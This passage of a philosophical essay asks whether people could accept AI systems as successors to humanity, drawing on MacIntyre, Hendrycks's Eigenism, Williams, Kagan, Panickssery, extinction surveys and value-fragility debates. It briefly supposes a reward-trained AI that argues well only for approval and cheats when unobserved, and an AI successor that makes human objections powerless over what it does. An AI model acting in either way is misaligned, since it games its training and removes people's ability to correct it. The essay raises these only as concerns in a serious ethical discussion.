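Because people convert, those who continue a tradition may not be the family of those who held it before. Peter has left his grandmother Teresa's Catholic tradition for a Buddhist one, while a woman in Lagos who becomes a Catholic has joined Teresa's tradition without being related to her. Teresa may be very glad of the woman in Lagos and feel that the Church's future is safer with her than with Peter, but she would not exchange Peter for her. Continuing the tradition is evidently a reason for gladness, but not the main reason Teresa is glad of her grandson.

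Converts don't leave everything behind either. MacIntyre thinks that people can have good reasons to leave one tradition for another, but that nobody can throw off a tradition completely. Descartes resolved to doubt everything he had learned, but he did so in Latin and French, using phrases from his schoolbooks. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* notes that even his famous "I think, therefore I am" can be found in St Augustine. Similarly, Peter probably argues for Buddhism in a way he learned at his mother's kitchen table.

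People who emigrate often know that their grandchildren will grow up in another culture, perhaps without the family's language. Callard says her parents explained their move to America as something they had done for her and her sister. Such parents put their children's welfare ahead of keeping the culture intact, or at least describe the choice that way afterwards. Their children can also participate fully in a tradition that their ancestors had no part in starting. A legal tradition, for example, can gain heirs through schooling and admission rather than ancestry, so a judge whose parents came from Vietnam can interpret the American constitution, and disagree with the men who wrote it, with as much authority as a colleague descended from one of them.

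Conquest is the most severe test of whether acceptance depends on cultural continuity, because it can end a people's tradition but leave them with descendants. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the governments of the United States and Canada put many Indigenous children in boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Some came home unable to talk to their grandparents. If acceptance depended on continuity, those grandparents should have been less glad that the children existed. It seems much more likely that they loved the children and hated what the schools had done to them.

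Persuasion was missing in these cases. Hanson remarks that European colonists often adopted local ways of life, while far fewer local people chose the European one. If so, argument explains little of the change that followed, since the colonisers mostly did not need to answer the people they ruled. Some of the conquered and enslaved later made themselves impossible to ignore. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, used the principles of the Declaration of Independence to condemn the country that had proclaimed them. He had become a formidable participant in American political debate, but he had no reason to be grateful for how he had entered it.

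### Systems trained on human writing

Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they take in much of what human cultures contain, including both sides of the dispute about usury. Hanson counts cultural inheritance as descent just as much as genetic inheritance. But there are several ways to be related to a culture, and some of them give no one a reason to be glad. Roman smelting left traces of lead in Greenland's ice, but the lead contains none of Rome's ideas. A library only stores a record of Roman law, while a lawyer who works within that law can defend a reading of it, hear an objection and change her mind.

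Human culture has certainly shaped language models, and they contain an extensive though imperfect record of it. It is much less clear whether they take part in its arguments. If Teresa asks a model why the Church changed its teaching on interest and then disputes the answer, the model will respond to her objection, which no library can do. It may even raise a consideration she has never met. But many models will defend either side on request, and an ordinary conversation leaves their training unchanged. The model trained on pre-1930 writing, described earlier, led people to revise their opinion of the past, but nothing they said to it could have changed the views it expressed to the next visitor.

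The blogger at Waggish takes MacIntyre to mean that people argue about a tradition mainly through their conflicting practices, so taking part requires more than producing sentences. A monk who refuses to charge interest and a banker who charges it disagree in this way, and each has something to lose by giving in. A chatbot that neither borrows nor lends has little at stake. A system that ran a bank's lending would be closer to taking part, provided that it could explain its decisions and would change them when somebody showed they were unjust.

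If an AI system changed a tradition's values, it would matter why. MacIntyre describes a child who learns chess because an adult gives him sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as he wants only the sweets, he has no reason not to cheat when nobody is looking. If he comes to enjoy the skill and imagination of the game itself, cheating would deprive him of what he wants. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that a grader approves of, so a system might argue well about justice only because arguing well earns approval. It could be hard to tell such a system from one that cared about justice, at least until it had an opportunity to cheat.

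AI systems could also take part in the tradition. If a population of them cared about what lenders owe to borrowers, knew what Aquinas had said, and felt obliged to explain where they differed from him, they would be continuing the argument much as the convert in Lagos does. This would be true even if their conclusions would shock everyone now alive. But people would also have to be able to answer them. If an AI successor had read everything humans ever wrote but made sure that no human objection could affect what it did, it would be treating human culture roughly as the boarding schools treated the cultures of their pupils.

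### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to put a number on ties of this kind. He proposes that people and AI systems alike should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely those others are connected to them. He applies the same idea to whole communities, whose officials should serve the community's own pattern of laws, memories, trust and history. The value of an outcome for a community is

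*S* = sum of *c* × *w*,

where the sum covers everyone who has wellbeing, *w* is how well each one's life is going, and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the community's pattern that each one carries. If *c* were 1 for everybody, this would be utilitarianism, the view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

In Hendrycks's version, the carriers of each piece of the pattern split the credit for it. If two people know a family story, each gets half the credit. A language that a billion people speak adds almost nothing to anyone's share. An AI system that had learned only what is in every system's training data would therefore have little connection to any one community, while a system that had spent years working with the same people might have a lot. Hendrycks also expects connection to weaken as information is passed on many times. His measure therefore counts the information that remains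 and gives no separate weight to the chain of carriers who passed it on.

He thinks this explains why a community should not let vast numbers of generic AI systems replace it, even if their total happiness would be greater. Suppose a village has 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 10. Together they carry the village's whole pattern, so *S* is 10. Half of the pattern is general knowledge and half is local history. Then 900 AI systems arrive with the same general knowledge and a wellbeing of 1 each. They take nine-tenths of the credit for the general half, or 0.45 of the whole, and the villagers keep 0.55. *S* falls to 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1, which is 5.95. Adding millions more systems would lower *S* only slightly further.

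But this protection depends on the newcomers being less happy than the villagers. If each system had a wellbeing of 20, their arrival would raise *S* to 14.5. If their wellbeing were above 20, replacing the villagers would score higher than leaving them alone, although all the local history would disappear. Dividing the credit limits how much the number of newcomers can raise *S*, but not how much their happiness can. Hendrycks suggests a variant in which losing an irreplaceable person counts so heavily that no gain elsewhere could make up for it. In that variant, however, the villagers are protected because they are irreplaceable, and their connection to one another matters much less.

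The rule for dividing credit also has a strange consequence for converts. In the example, *S* fell by four points because less happy newcomers knew some of the same things as the villagers, although no villager was worse off. By the same calculation, missionaries who taught the faith to people poorer and unhappier than themselves would make things worse from their own community's point of view. Teresa would find this absurd. She thinks her faith is worth having partly because anyone can share it, and she would be delighted if a billion more people did.

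Using information to measure a tie between generations has a deeper problem. Hendrycks starts with a standard measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. A son who disagreed with his father on every subject would score as highly as one who always agreed, because in both cases you could work out the father's opinions from the son's. This may be less of a mistake than it looks, since an opponent can be a closer heir than someone who has never thought about the question. But the measure would not distinguish a son who had considered his father's reasons from one who contradicted him out of habit. Hendrycks acknowledges that there may be better ways to define connection.

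His practical advice does not depend on the formula. He thinks AI systems should enter society gradually, through particular roles and lasting relationships, and should have little autonomy until they are part of it. People who had worked with a system for ten years would at least have had time to find out whether it responded to correction.

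## Shared human nature and loyalty to the species

Teresa's descendants in 2200 may have forgotten her religion and her language, and they will have very few of her genes, but they will almost certainly be human. Many people would give this as their reason for caring about such descendants. They could mean that the descendants belong to Teresa's group, and that she is loyal to it as other people are loyal to a country. They could mean that the descendants will have capacities she values, such as consciousness, love and a sense of humour. Or they could mean that the descendants will live the kind of life she has lived, in which people are born helpless, grow up slowly, fall ill and die. An AI successor might have the capacities without belonging to the group or living that kind of life.

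### Williams and the charge of speciesism

Bernard Williams defends loyalty to the species in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He thinks human beings matter to us because we are human, and that our special concern for them need not express anything more. He does not think they matter to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking what they are like.

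Peter Singer calls this kind of preference speciesism. *Science and Speciesism* gives his definition from *Animal Liberation* (1975), a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Singer and others who object to speciesism compare it to racism. "He's one of us" is a bad reason for a white employer to hire a white applicant, and it is not obvious why it should become a good reason when the group is larger. Singer thinks that killing a human being is usually worse than killing an animal because humans usually have greater self-awareness, rationality and autonomy, and that we should therefore ask whether each individual has these characteristics, whatever its species.

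Williams replies that few racists have relied on race alone. When challenged, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who put humans first don't usually rely on such a claim, so nobody can refute them in the same way. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they are unprejudiced. He also asks why self-awareness should matter if being human does not. If it matters because we value it, we value human beings too. If a world with self-awareness is simply better, he suspects that this again assumes things can be valuable from the universe's point of view.

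This gives the two starting points equal standing, but it doesn't show that either is right. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, objects that people can value complex cultures wherever they find them, including among animals, so having a complex culture is a reason in a way that "they're human" is not. The notes also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable. Most people approve of loyalty to friends and disapprove of loyalty to a race, and Williams doesn't explain why loyalty to the species is more like loyalty to friends.

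Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams by pointing to common human practices. For example, we don't eat our dead, although a corpse has no self-awareness to respect. This is good evidence that being human matters to people regardless of anyone's capacities. A critic could still say that some of our practices need changing.

### Whose side to take

Williams tests these loyalties with several stories about visitors from space. In one, they are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live very close to us. In another, they are pleasant to look at, benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Williams expects people to divide into collaborators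 and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to the species. He thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human.

He then supposes the wise visitors conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe won't improve until we are gone. Someone who had collaborated on principle might have to agree, since any reluctance could be one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

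Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing us, but if that were so, he would reject the instinct to side with the species. The philosopher Julian Savulescu says instead that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial morality could justify resistance.

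Williams also doubts that anyone can use the impartial standpoint from which the visitors would judge us. He imagines an observer who feels all the suffering in the world as vividly as his own, and thinks such an observer would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would feel all the happiness too. Grau thinks the happiness would be little consolation to anyone who felt that much pain. Even if Grau is right, people can try to be fair to strangers without feeling everything strangers feel, so this objection does not refute impartial morality.

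If Williams is right, Teresa can side with her descendants in 2200 without claiming that they are better than the visitors. They would belong to her group whatever their values, so loyalty could explain why she would accept them even if they were cruel. But loyalty is not quite the same as gladness, since a patriot may want her country to survive and still be ashamed of what it has become.

Shared humanity could not be a reason to accept an AI successor, because the successor would not be human. A species has no procedure for admitting outsiders like the one countries use to make foreigners citizens. People could decide to be loyal to a wider group that included AI systems, but they would need a reason other than loyalty to the species.

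### Persons and possible persons

Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling, but came to doubt that Singer had shown the preference for humans to be mere prejudice. He also thinks most people are not really speciesists. Someone watching a film about a homesick alien stranded on Earth doesn't usually think its suffering counts for less because it isn't human. Kagan suggests that people give special weight to the interests of anyone who is a person, meaning a rational and self-conscious being, or who could have been one. He calls this view modal personism. It gives a woman who has had severe brain damage since birth a higher standing than a dog with similar abilities, because she could have been a person and the dog could not.

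It can be hard to say who could have been a person. In *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), Jeff McMahan agrees that a person can become severely impaired and still exist. He thinks it is a very different claim that a person could have existed in an organism that never had the genes for a brain capable of a person's mental life. Other critics ask why unrealised possibilities should count at all, since a footballer who misses a kick he could have made gets no points. If genetic engineering could one day turn dogs into persons, Kagan's view might also have to include every dog.

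A rational, self-conscious AI successor would be a person on Kagan's view, whatever it was made of. If it was not self-conscious, its defenders might say that its developers could have trained it to be. That argument would face a version of McMahan's difficulty, because different training might have produced a different system rather than a better version of the same one.

But Kagan's view is about how much an individual's interests count. On that view, it could be wrong for people to mistreat an AI successor even if they had no reason to welcome it in place of their descendants.

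### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) accepts that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she complains that successionists leave no place for this preference. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she would not choose that future over one with human descendants.

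Panickssery says that her preference is hardwired by biology. One reader replied that a desire to hurt opponents is hardwired too, and that people can work hard to suppress it. The origin of a preference doesn't justify it. But Panickssery could answer that hurting opponents wrongs them, whereas declining to create a successor wrongs nobody, because the successor doesn't exist yet. That answer would not apply to destroying a conscious AI system that already existed.

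She would accept very large changes if they were gradual and each generation endorsed the next. Her example is the evolution of humans from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be as admirable as humans, but they are not the chimpanzees' descendants.

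This example suggests that Panickssery is not attached to the species as such, because humans and chimpanzees belong to different species. She seems to care about an unbroken line of descent and about everyone in it. She says she values her children whether or not they will have children of their own. She might therefore accept a simulation of her family's future evolution, as long as it ran without errors and everyone in it really lived. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on every step. An AI successor that began as simulated people might satisfy her, but she thinks AI researchers aren't building anything like this.

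Matthew Barnett, who would give AI systems some control of the future, feels much more loyalty to people alive now than to the human species including all its possible descendants. If AI arrives sooner, medicine may advance in time to save old people who would otherwise die. He considers this one of the best arguments for speed, though he agrees it has to be weighed against the risks. He also sees no strong reason to count possible human descendants as part of his group but not possible AI systems.

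Barnett's view fits Teresa's feelings about Joan and Peter better than her feelings about people in 2200, who are not yet alive. But it doesn't give her a reason to welcome an AI successor either. On this view, we should favour whichever future is best for the living, and many of them care about what happens after they die. If Teresa wants there to be human beings in 2200, someone loyal to her should count that wish along with her wish for better medicine.

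Some people are loyal to something beyond both the living and their possible descendants. According to *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes as though humanity were something greater than its members, which could remain the same thing even if different people replaced them all. He seems to treat human cooperation as part of it. A successionist might say that AI systems could carry on this cooperative project, but Ord describes *human* cooperation, so the successionist would have to show why the cooperation need not be human.

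### How people judge human extinction

If people are loyal to the species, they should mind its extinction for more than the deaths involved. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Far fewer additional people die between the second and third, so anyone who chose that difference thought extinction was uniquely bad.

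The researchers gave other participants altered versions of the outcomes. The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
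| It kills people, and humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people who read the plain version seem to have been thinking about the victims. By contrast, of 28 people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. The sterility version comes closest to isolating the loss of descendants, because nobody is killed. Still, most participants thought that the first 80% mattered more than the last 20%. But mass sterility would also deprive billions of living people of children they wanted, so the participants' answers may reflect sympathy for those people more than indifference to the species.

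The large effect of describing a wonderful future, with no more war, crime or sadness, suggests that how much people value the species' survival depends on what its future would be like. Someone who was simply loyal to humanity would want it to survive even if its future were ordinary. However, the description also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and that humanity would otherwise last a very long time, whereas the reminder said only that it could. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the research, Schubert (2018) warned that this was a very strong manipulation and that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people.

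In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. In the United States, 69% of one sample of 185 people and 66% of another of 251 said it would be bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Between 7% and 9% in each sample said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

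None of these versions included a successor to humanity. The wonderful future belonged to human beings, so the 77% were not comparing humans with a better successor. Coleman and colleagues' participants gave three main reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. An AI successor might preserve the progress, and a peaceful transition might avoid the pain. The duty to future generations would remain, unless people thought AI systems could be those generations. Researchers could test this by adding two versions in which people die out peacefully and AI systems carry on their work, one where the systems are conscious and one where they feel nothing.

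### Traits that a successor might share

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander starts with a 2015 quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander says he could take either side, depending on what the AI systems were like. He could accept a future in which they remembered humans fondly, argued about politics and made art we could not understand, but not one in which a single unconscious system killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips.

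He lists several traits that would make him readier to accept AI systems as successors. One is consciousness, because he thinks its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. He would also like them to be many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but he isn't sure that a society of them would be more like a nation than a single mind. He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal requires some science, so even a system whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics. Art and music are less certain, because they may come from human drives to impress one another or from accidents of how our brains work. Developers who trained a system ruthlessly for one purpose might produce one that makes neither.

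Alexander doesn't expect people to secure these traits by merging with AI. People have never merged with their swords or cars, and although teams of humans and computers played the best chess for a time, the humans eventually stopped contributing anything.

Most of the capacities people value in their descendants depend at least partly on consciousness. A language model can write a joke and explain why it is funny, but if it feels nothing, it isn't amused. A system might look after someone patiently for years, but whether it loved them would depend partly on whether it felt anything for them. Alexander hopes that consciousness comes with any sufficiently capable processing of information, but he recognises that it may require something much more specific. AI systems have nothing resembling the brain waves linked to consciousness in humans, and he doesn't know whether they would need them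 to be conscious. Greater intelligence would not settle this, because the question is whether something can be intelligent without being conscious.

This uncertainty gives people who care only about consciousness a reason to prefer human descendants. Teresa can be almost sure that people in 2200 will feel joy and pain, because they will have brains much like hers. She can't be nearly as sure that an AI successor will. She would then value being human only as a sign of consciousness, so her preference should weaken if scientists found a reliable way to tell that AI systems were conscious.

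Alexander still feels some resistance to a successor that has every trait on his list. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, but he would still want humans to defeat them, and he bets that Page would too. He thinks this is no more speciesist than it was racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. The aliens would violate rights to life, liberty and property, so he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace humanity by force.

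Rights explain resistance to Alexander's aliens without any loyalty to the species, since the same rights would protect peaceful aliens from us. They would also be a reason to object to Williams's benevolent managers if the managers changed people's culture without consent. Loyalty makes a difference when nobody's rights are at stake. If people freely stopped having children and left the world to kind, conscious machines, Alexander might not object much, but Panickssery would still have lost what she wanted.

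### A shared form of life

Savulescu objects to Williams that species is an arbitrary biological category, defined by chromosomes or by who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the human population is based on silicon instead of carbon. He thinks hardly anyone would care much, and concludes that species membership can't be what matters. Grau answers that we would still regard these people as human. On his view, being human is an everyday idea that people had long before they knew about genes. He quotes Raimond Gaita, who thinks we build this idea out of our responses to one another.

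These silicon people would have had childhoods and toothache, and they would have sat with dying parents. If one of them wrote a letter about the death of a child, Teresa could understand it at once. She could do the same with a letter from the fourteenth century, even if the writer's religion seemed bizarre to her. She may expect to understand people in 2200 the same way. This could make her feel close to them even if she knows nothing about their values, although people who live similar lives may also come to share some values.

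An AI successor of the kind developers now build would share little of this life. It would not begin as a baby who depended on its parents, and its makers could copy it, pause it or restore an earlier version. It might lose things it cared about, but losing a task or a stored memory is very different from losing a child. Even if it were conscious, it might therefore find much of what matters to Teresa hard to understand except by description. A machine could in principle grow up in a family and grow old, as Savulescu's silicon people do, and it would then have as good a claim on this ground as they have, though hardly anyone would build an AI system to be helpless for years and then die.

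Human descendants could lose this form of life too. If medicine ended ageing and most illness, and people could restore themselves from stored copies, somebody in the year 3000 might share Teresa's genes but still find her fear of death as foreign as an AI system would.

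## Whether acceptance assumes a minimum of shared values

People who live similar lives tend to share at least a few values, such as care for their children and a dislike of pain. Teresa has never known anyone who lacked all of these. She might say that she would be glad of her descendants whatever they came to value, but she has only ever had to accept common human values. Perhaps acceptance requires a minimum of shared values, and seems unconditional only because almost every descendant has met that minimum.

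### Posterity and the good life

Some philosophers have made shared values a condition of concern for posterity. They were writing about what we owe later generations, such as clean water, and people can owe a stranger a great deal without being glad that the stranger exists. But they also had to decide how different later people could become before we no longer had any special connection to them.

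In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), Martin Golding discussed generations so remote that we can't expect to share a common life with them. He thought we have obligations to them only to the extent that they belong to our moral community. To belong, they must share our social ideal, which is roughly our conception of a good life for human beings. This condition has some appeal, because if people in the year 3000 wanted nothing that we think worth having, our libraries and forests would be no use to them, and we might see no point in supplying what they did want.

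Nobody knows what people will value in the year 3000, so on Golding's view nobody can be sure that we owe them anything. Partridge (1981), in *What Do We Owe Posterity?*, lists this among the arguments against duties to posterity and gives the usual reply that we are just as ignorant of the tastes and desires of many people alive today, and it is still wrong to endanger them.

Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, groups Golding with the ethicist Daniel Callahan, who also revived an older idea of a community of the living, the dead and the unborn. Callahan relied more on comparing us to parents, since later generations will owe their existence to us. This comparison suggests a reply to Golding. Parents are responsible for a child before anyone can tell what the child will value, so if our responsibility to later people comes from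 bringing them into existence, it can't depend on how their values turn out.

Other critics thought Golding's condition excluded too many people. Forrester quotes Brian Barry's complaint that we would have obligations only to people whose way of life we expected to find acceptable enough to include them. Clayton Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, objects to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism". Under that condition, a society of slave-owners would owe a great deal to descendants who kept slaves and little or nothing to descendants who freed them.

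In *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), de-Shalit leaves more room for moral change, because he thinks members of a community that spans generations must be free to criticise its values, alter them or leave. In *Future Generations*, Partridge (2001) explains that de-Shalit counts people as a community if they deal with each other in daily life, interact culturally or are morally similar. People whose lives don't overlap can't deal with each other, but later people can respond to what earlier ones wrote and built. The shared outlook that lets them keep debating also slowly changes, so de-Shalit concludes that it will eventually become questionable whether remote generations still belong to the same community.

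De-Shalit argues that our duty to provide later generations with goods fades as they become more remote. He thinks most people would listen to an argument for sharing coal with people six or twelve generations from now, but would find the same argument ridiculous if it were about people in the year 3993. He holds that we still have strong duties not to do remote people enormous harm, and compares these to what many Westerners feel about starving people in Somalia, with whom they share no community.

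Strole, in *Rights, Obligations and Future Generations*, reaches a similar conclusion. If we launched a satellite that would explode in 200 years and kill many people, we would violate their right to life, whatever they believed. But people have a right to a lawyer in a criminal trial because their particular society values and guarantees it. Strole thinks we have obligations about such values only to the generations immediately after us. Lancaster University's course notes *IEP 511* describe graffiti on the fence around a new cultural centre in Melbourne, which read "And this too shall pass". Even if nothing of our culture survived, it would be wrong to leave our nuclear waste to the people living there.

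Bryan Norton gives an example of why shared values still matter. One generation saves a rare wetland, and the next, which has no interest in nature, drains it to build a drive-in McDonald's. The people who saved the wetland would not think they had succeeded, because they wanted heirs who would love it as they did.

If de-Shalit and Strole are right, a difference in values could end only part of Teresa's concern for her remote descendants. She must not poison them, just as she must not poison strangers abroad. But if they shared too few of her values, she might have no more reason to be glad of them than of those strangers.

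### The narrow range of human values

If acceptance does require a minimum of shared values, few descendants fall below it. This may be because human biology and upbringing keep people's values within limits. People feel pain and begin life helpless, and nearly all of them want company and respect. They also learn their first values from people who are already alive. *Future Rights and Present Virtue* (1999) points out that each generation shapes the preferences of later ones, whose tastes will depend, for example, on whether they ever see clear skies or equatorial forests. If these limits hold, parents who accept a child "whatever she comes to value" are agreeing only to a fairly small range of values.

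Upbringing limits descendants' values less than biology does, because small departures from parents' values can add up over many generations. Only biology could keep a lineage's values within the same range for thousands of years.

Hanson asks why people who accept human descendants with different values are more particular about digital minds. Readers reply that our biological descendants can only invent cultures that a human mind with human emotions can produce, while nothing keeps digital minds within that range. A Stone Age hunter-gatherer would find the modern world baffling and might think it had lost much of value, but he would see families, love and beauty in it, which he would not see in a future full of spotless, empty houses. Readers also argue that people sometimes come to believe they are Jesus but hardly ever that they are the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas engineers can much more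 easily push a digital mind toward a belief like that. Hanson answers that the range of human values is already frightening enough.

The life of Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, lends some support to Hanson. Höss grew up in a devout Catholic family, and his father hoped he would become a priest. He left the Church as a young man, as Joan did at twenty-two, and went on to run a camp where the Nazis murdered about a million people. He lived beside it with his wife and five children, and by his own account was devoted to them. Many of his values, such as family life, hard work and loyalty, would have been familiar to the people he killed.

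His case suggests that we should separate a floor of recognisable values from a floor of decency. People meet the first if they care about at least some things that we can see are worthwhile. To meet the second, they must also care enough about others not to torment or kill them. Biology and upbringing may well keep nearly everyone's values recognisable, but they don't make everyone decent. The narrow range therefore gives Teresa good reason to expect to understand her descendants, but much less reason to expect to approve of how they treat people.

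A parent can still be glad of a child who falls below a minimum of decency. Sue Klebold remained glad of her son after he took part in the Columbine murders, and many parents who lose contact with a child over values still grieve for the child. Parents' acceptance may require no minimum of decency, or only a very low one. It is harder to say whether it requires recognisable values, because probably no child has ever clearly lacked them.

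### A lineage that changes by small steps

An invented case can cover more generations than any real family could observe. Suppose Teresa could see the next thirty generations of her descendants, about 900 years, and their values changed so gradually that every parent and child agreed on nearly everything. She might react as follows.

| Generation | What they value | Does she endorse their values? | Is she glad of them? | Would she leave them the world? |
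|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (Joan) | Useful work, independence and decency | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 8th | Useful work and independence, but they despise pity | Much less | Yes | With misgivings |
| 15th | Their own families and the humiliation of everyone else | Hardly at all | Perhaps | No |
| 30th | Only other people's suffering | No | No | No |

Teresa's endorsement was incomplete from the start, since she thinks Joan is wrong about God. She would probably stop being willing to leave her descendants the world between the eighth and fifteenth generations, when other people would no longer be safe from them. She might be glad of her descendants a little longer, since people in the fifteenth generation still sing to their babies. She could be glad that they exist while wishing that somebody else were in charge. By the thirtieth generation, she would have nothing left to be glad of, and her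 descendants' victims would have been better off if her line had died out.

Parents within the line would judge differently. A mother in the fourteenth generation who had nursed her son through a fever would be glad of him for much the same reasons that Teresa is glad of Joan, and would barely notice that he was a little crueller than she was. Nearly every parent in the line could be glad of every child, even as the family turned into torturers. The exceptions would be in the last few generations, because people who valued nothing but others' suffering would not love their own children either. A long record of parents accepting their children is therefore poor evidence that acceptance requires no minimum of shared values.

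Thirty steps together can end Teresa's acceptance even if no single step is large enough to end it, just as a man can go bald even though losing one hair never makes the difference. But because there may be no exact generation at which her acceptance ends, the example fits a gradual decline in acceptance as well as it fits a minimum of shared values.

Now suppose the line changes differently. In the eighth generation, Teresa's descendants are engineers who build sea walls to protect their towns. By the fifteenth, they care more about the walls than the towns, and have given up music and most of their friendships to spend more time building. By the thirtieth, all they want is straight coastlines. They harm nobody, and they have children only so the work will continue.

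Nothing about people who only straightened coastlines would horrify Teresa, but she couldn't see anything worthwhile in it and would probably not be glad of them. She might still trust them to look after a world they shared with others, as long as they could be relied on to leave the others alone, just as someone may entrust her estate to a punctual bank she has no affection for. Her cruel descendants are the opposite case, because she would stop trusting them before she stopped being glad of them. If nobody but the coastline straighteners were left, she would probably think the world was wasted on them.

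These are guesses about one woman's reactions, and someone who cared a great deal about ancestry might be glad of the coast-straighteners to the end. But the two lines suggest that a person can stop being glad of her descendants while still trusting them, or the reverse.

### Small differences and great power

The harm that heirs with different values can do depends on how much power they have, whether they are human or artificial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that value is fragile: a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worthless. A powerful system that cared about everything we care about except avoiding boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. One that did not care about contact with reality might put everybody into machines that gave them pleasant illusions.

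A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose Teresa thinks a good society needs both happiness and truth, and scores a society by multiplying the two. Her neighbour cares only about happiness. Their society puts five units of effort into happiness and five into truth, so Teresa scores it at 5 × 5, or 25. If the neighbour has enough influence to move one unit from truth to happiness, her score falls only to 6 × 4, or 24. If he has complete control, he moves all five and her score falls to 10 × 0, or zero, even though his values are the same in both cases.

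In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that the argument from fragile value isn't limited to AI. People's values differ too, and some of his friends would be content with pleasant illusions or a perfect experience on repeat. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future that these friends controlled could be as worthless as one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to have conflicting drives, and their eventual goals to depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts, which Carlsmith thinks is also true of people.

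He borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, nearly every moral system condemns stealing from the poor. But with unlimited power, people who want as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while people who want only to prevent suffering might prefer it empty.

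If we took this reasoning to its limit, each of us would trust only our present selves with the future, because even reading a book or falling in love might slightly change our values. This is the deeper atheism of Carlsmith's title. Neither he nor Yudkowsky holds this view, and Carlsmith thinks it should make us re-examine the assumptions that lead towards it.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that selfish desires are easy to satisfy, so someone with a galaxy's resources would soon have enough for their family and would use the rest for everyone's benefit. But if human desires can be satisfied this easily, developers might be able to give AI systems desires that can be too.

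Katja Grace questions whether value is fragile, pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to differ slightly. Removing consciousness from the future is a large change, even though it takes few words to describe. His examples therefore don't show that every small change would ruin everything, and Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

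The reply that best explains Teresa's attitude is that Joan will have only a small share of the world's power, and only for one lifetime. Teresa therefore never asked what Joan would do as ruler of the universe. As Carlsmith notes, people lived together before AI without identical values. They relied partly on laws, incentives and limits on what anyone could do, so they seldom had to find out how others would behave without those constraints. In the same way, Teresa can accept Joan without knowing whether Joan's values would pass Yudkowsky's test.

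A reader of Carlsmith's essay takes this point further, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too, since every new person has their own values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But the reader doubts that living among 800 million people would be better than living among 8 billion, or that 8 billion people would be better than 80 billion human-level minds, nine-tenths of them AI systems.

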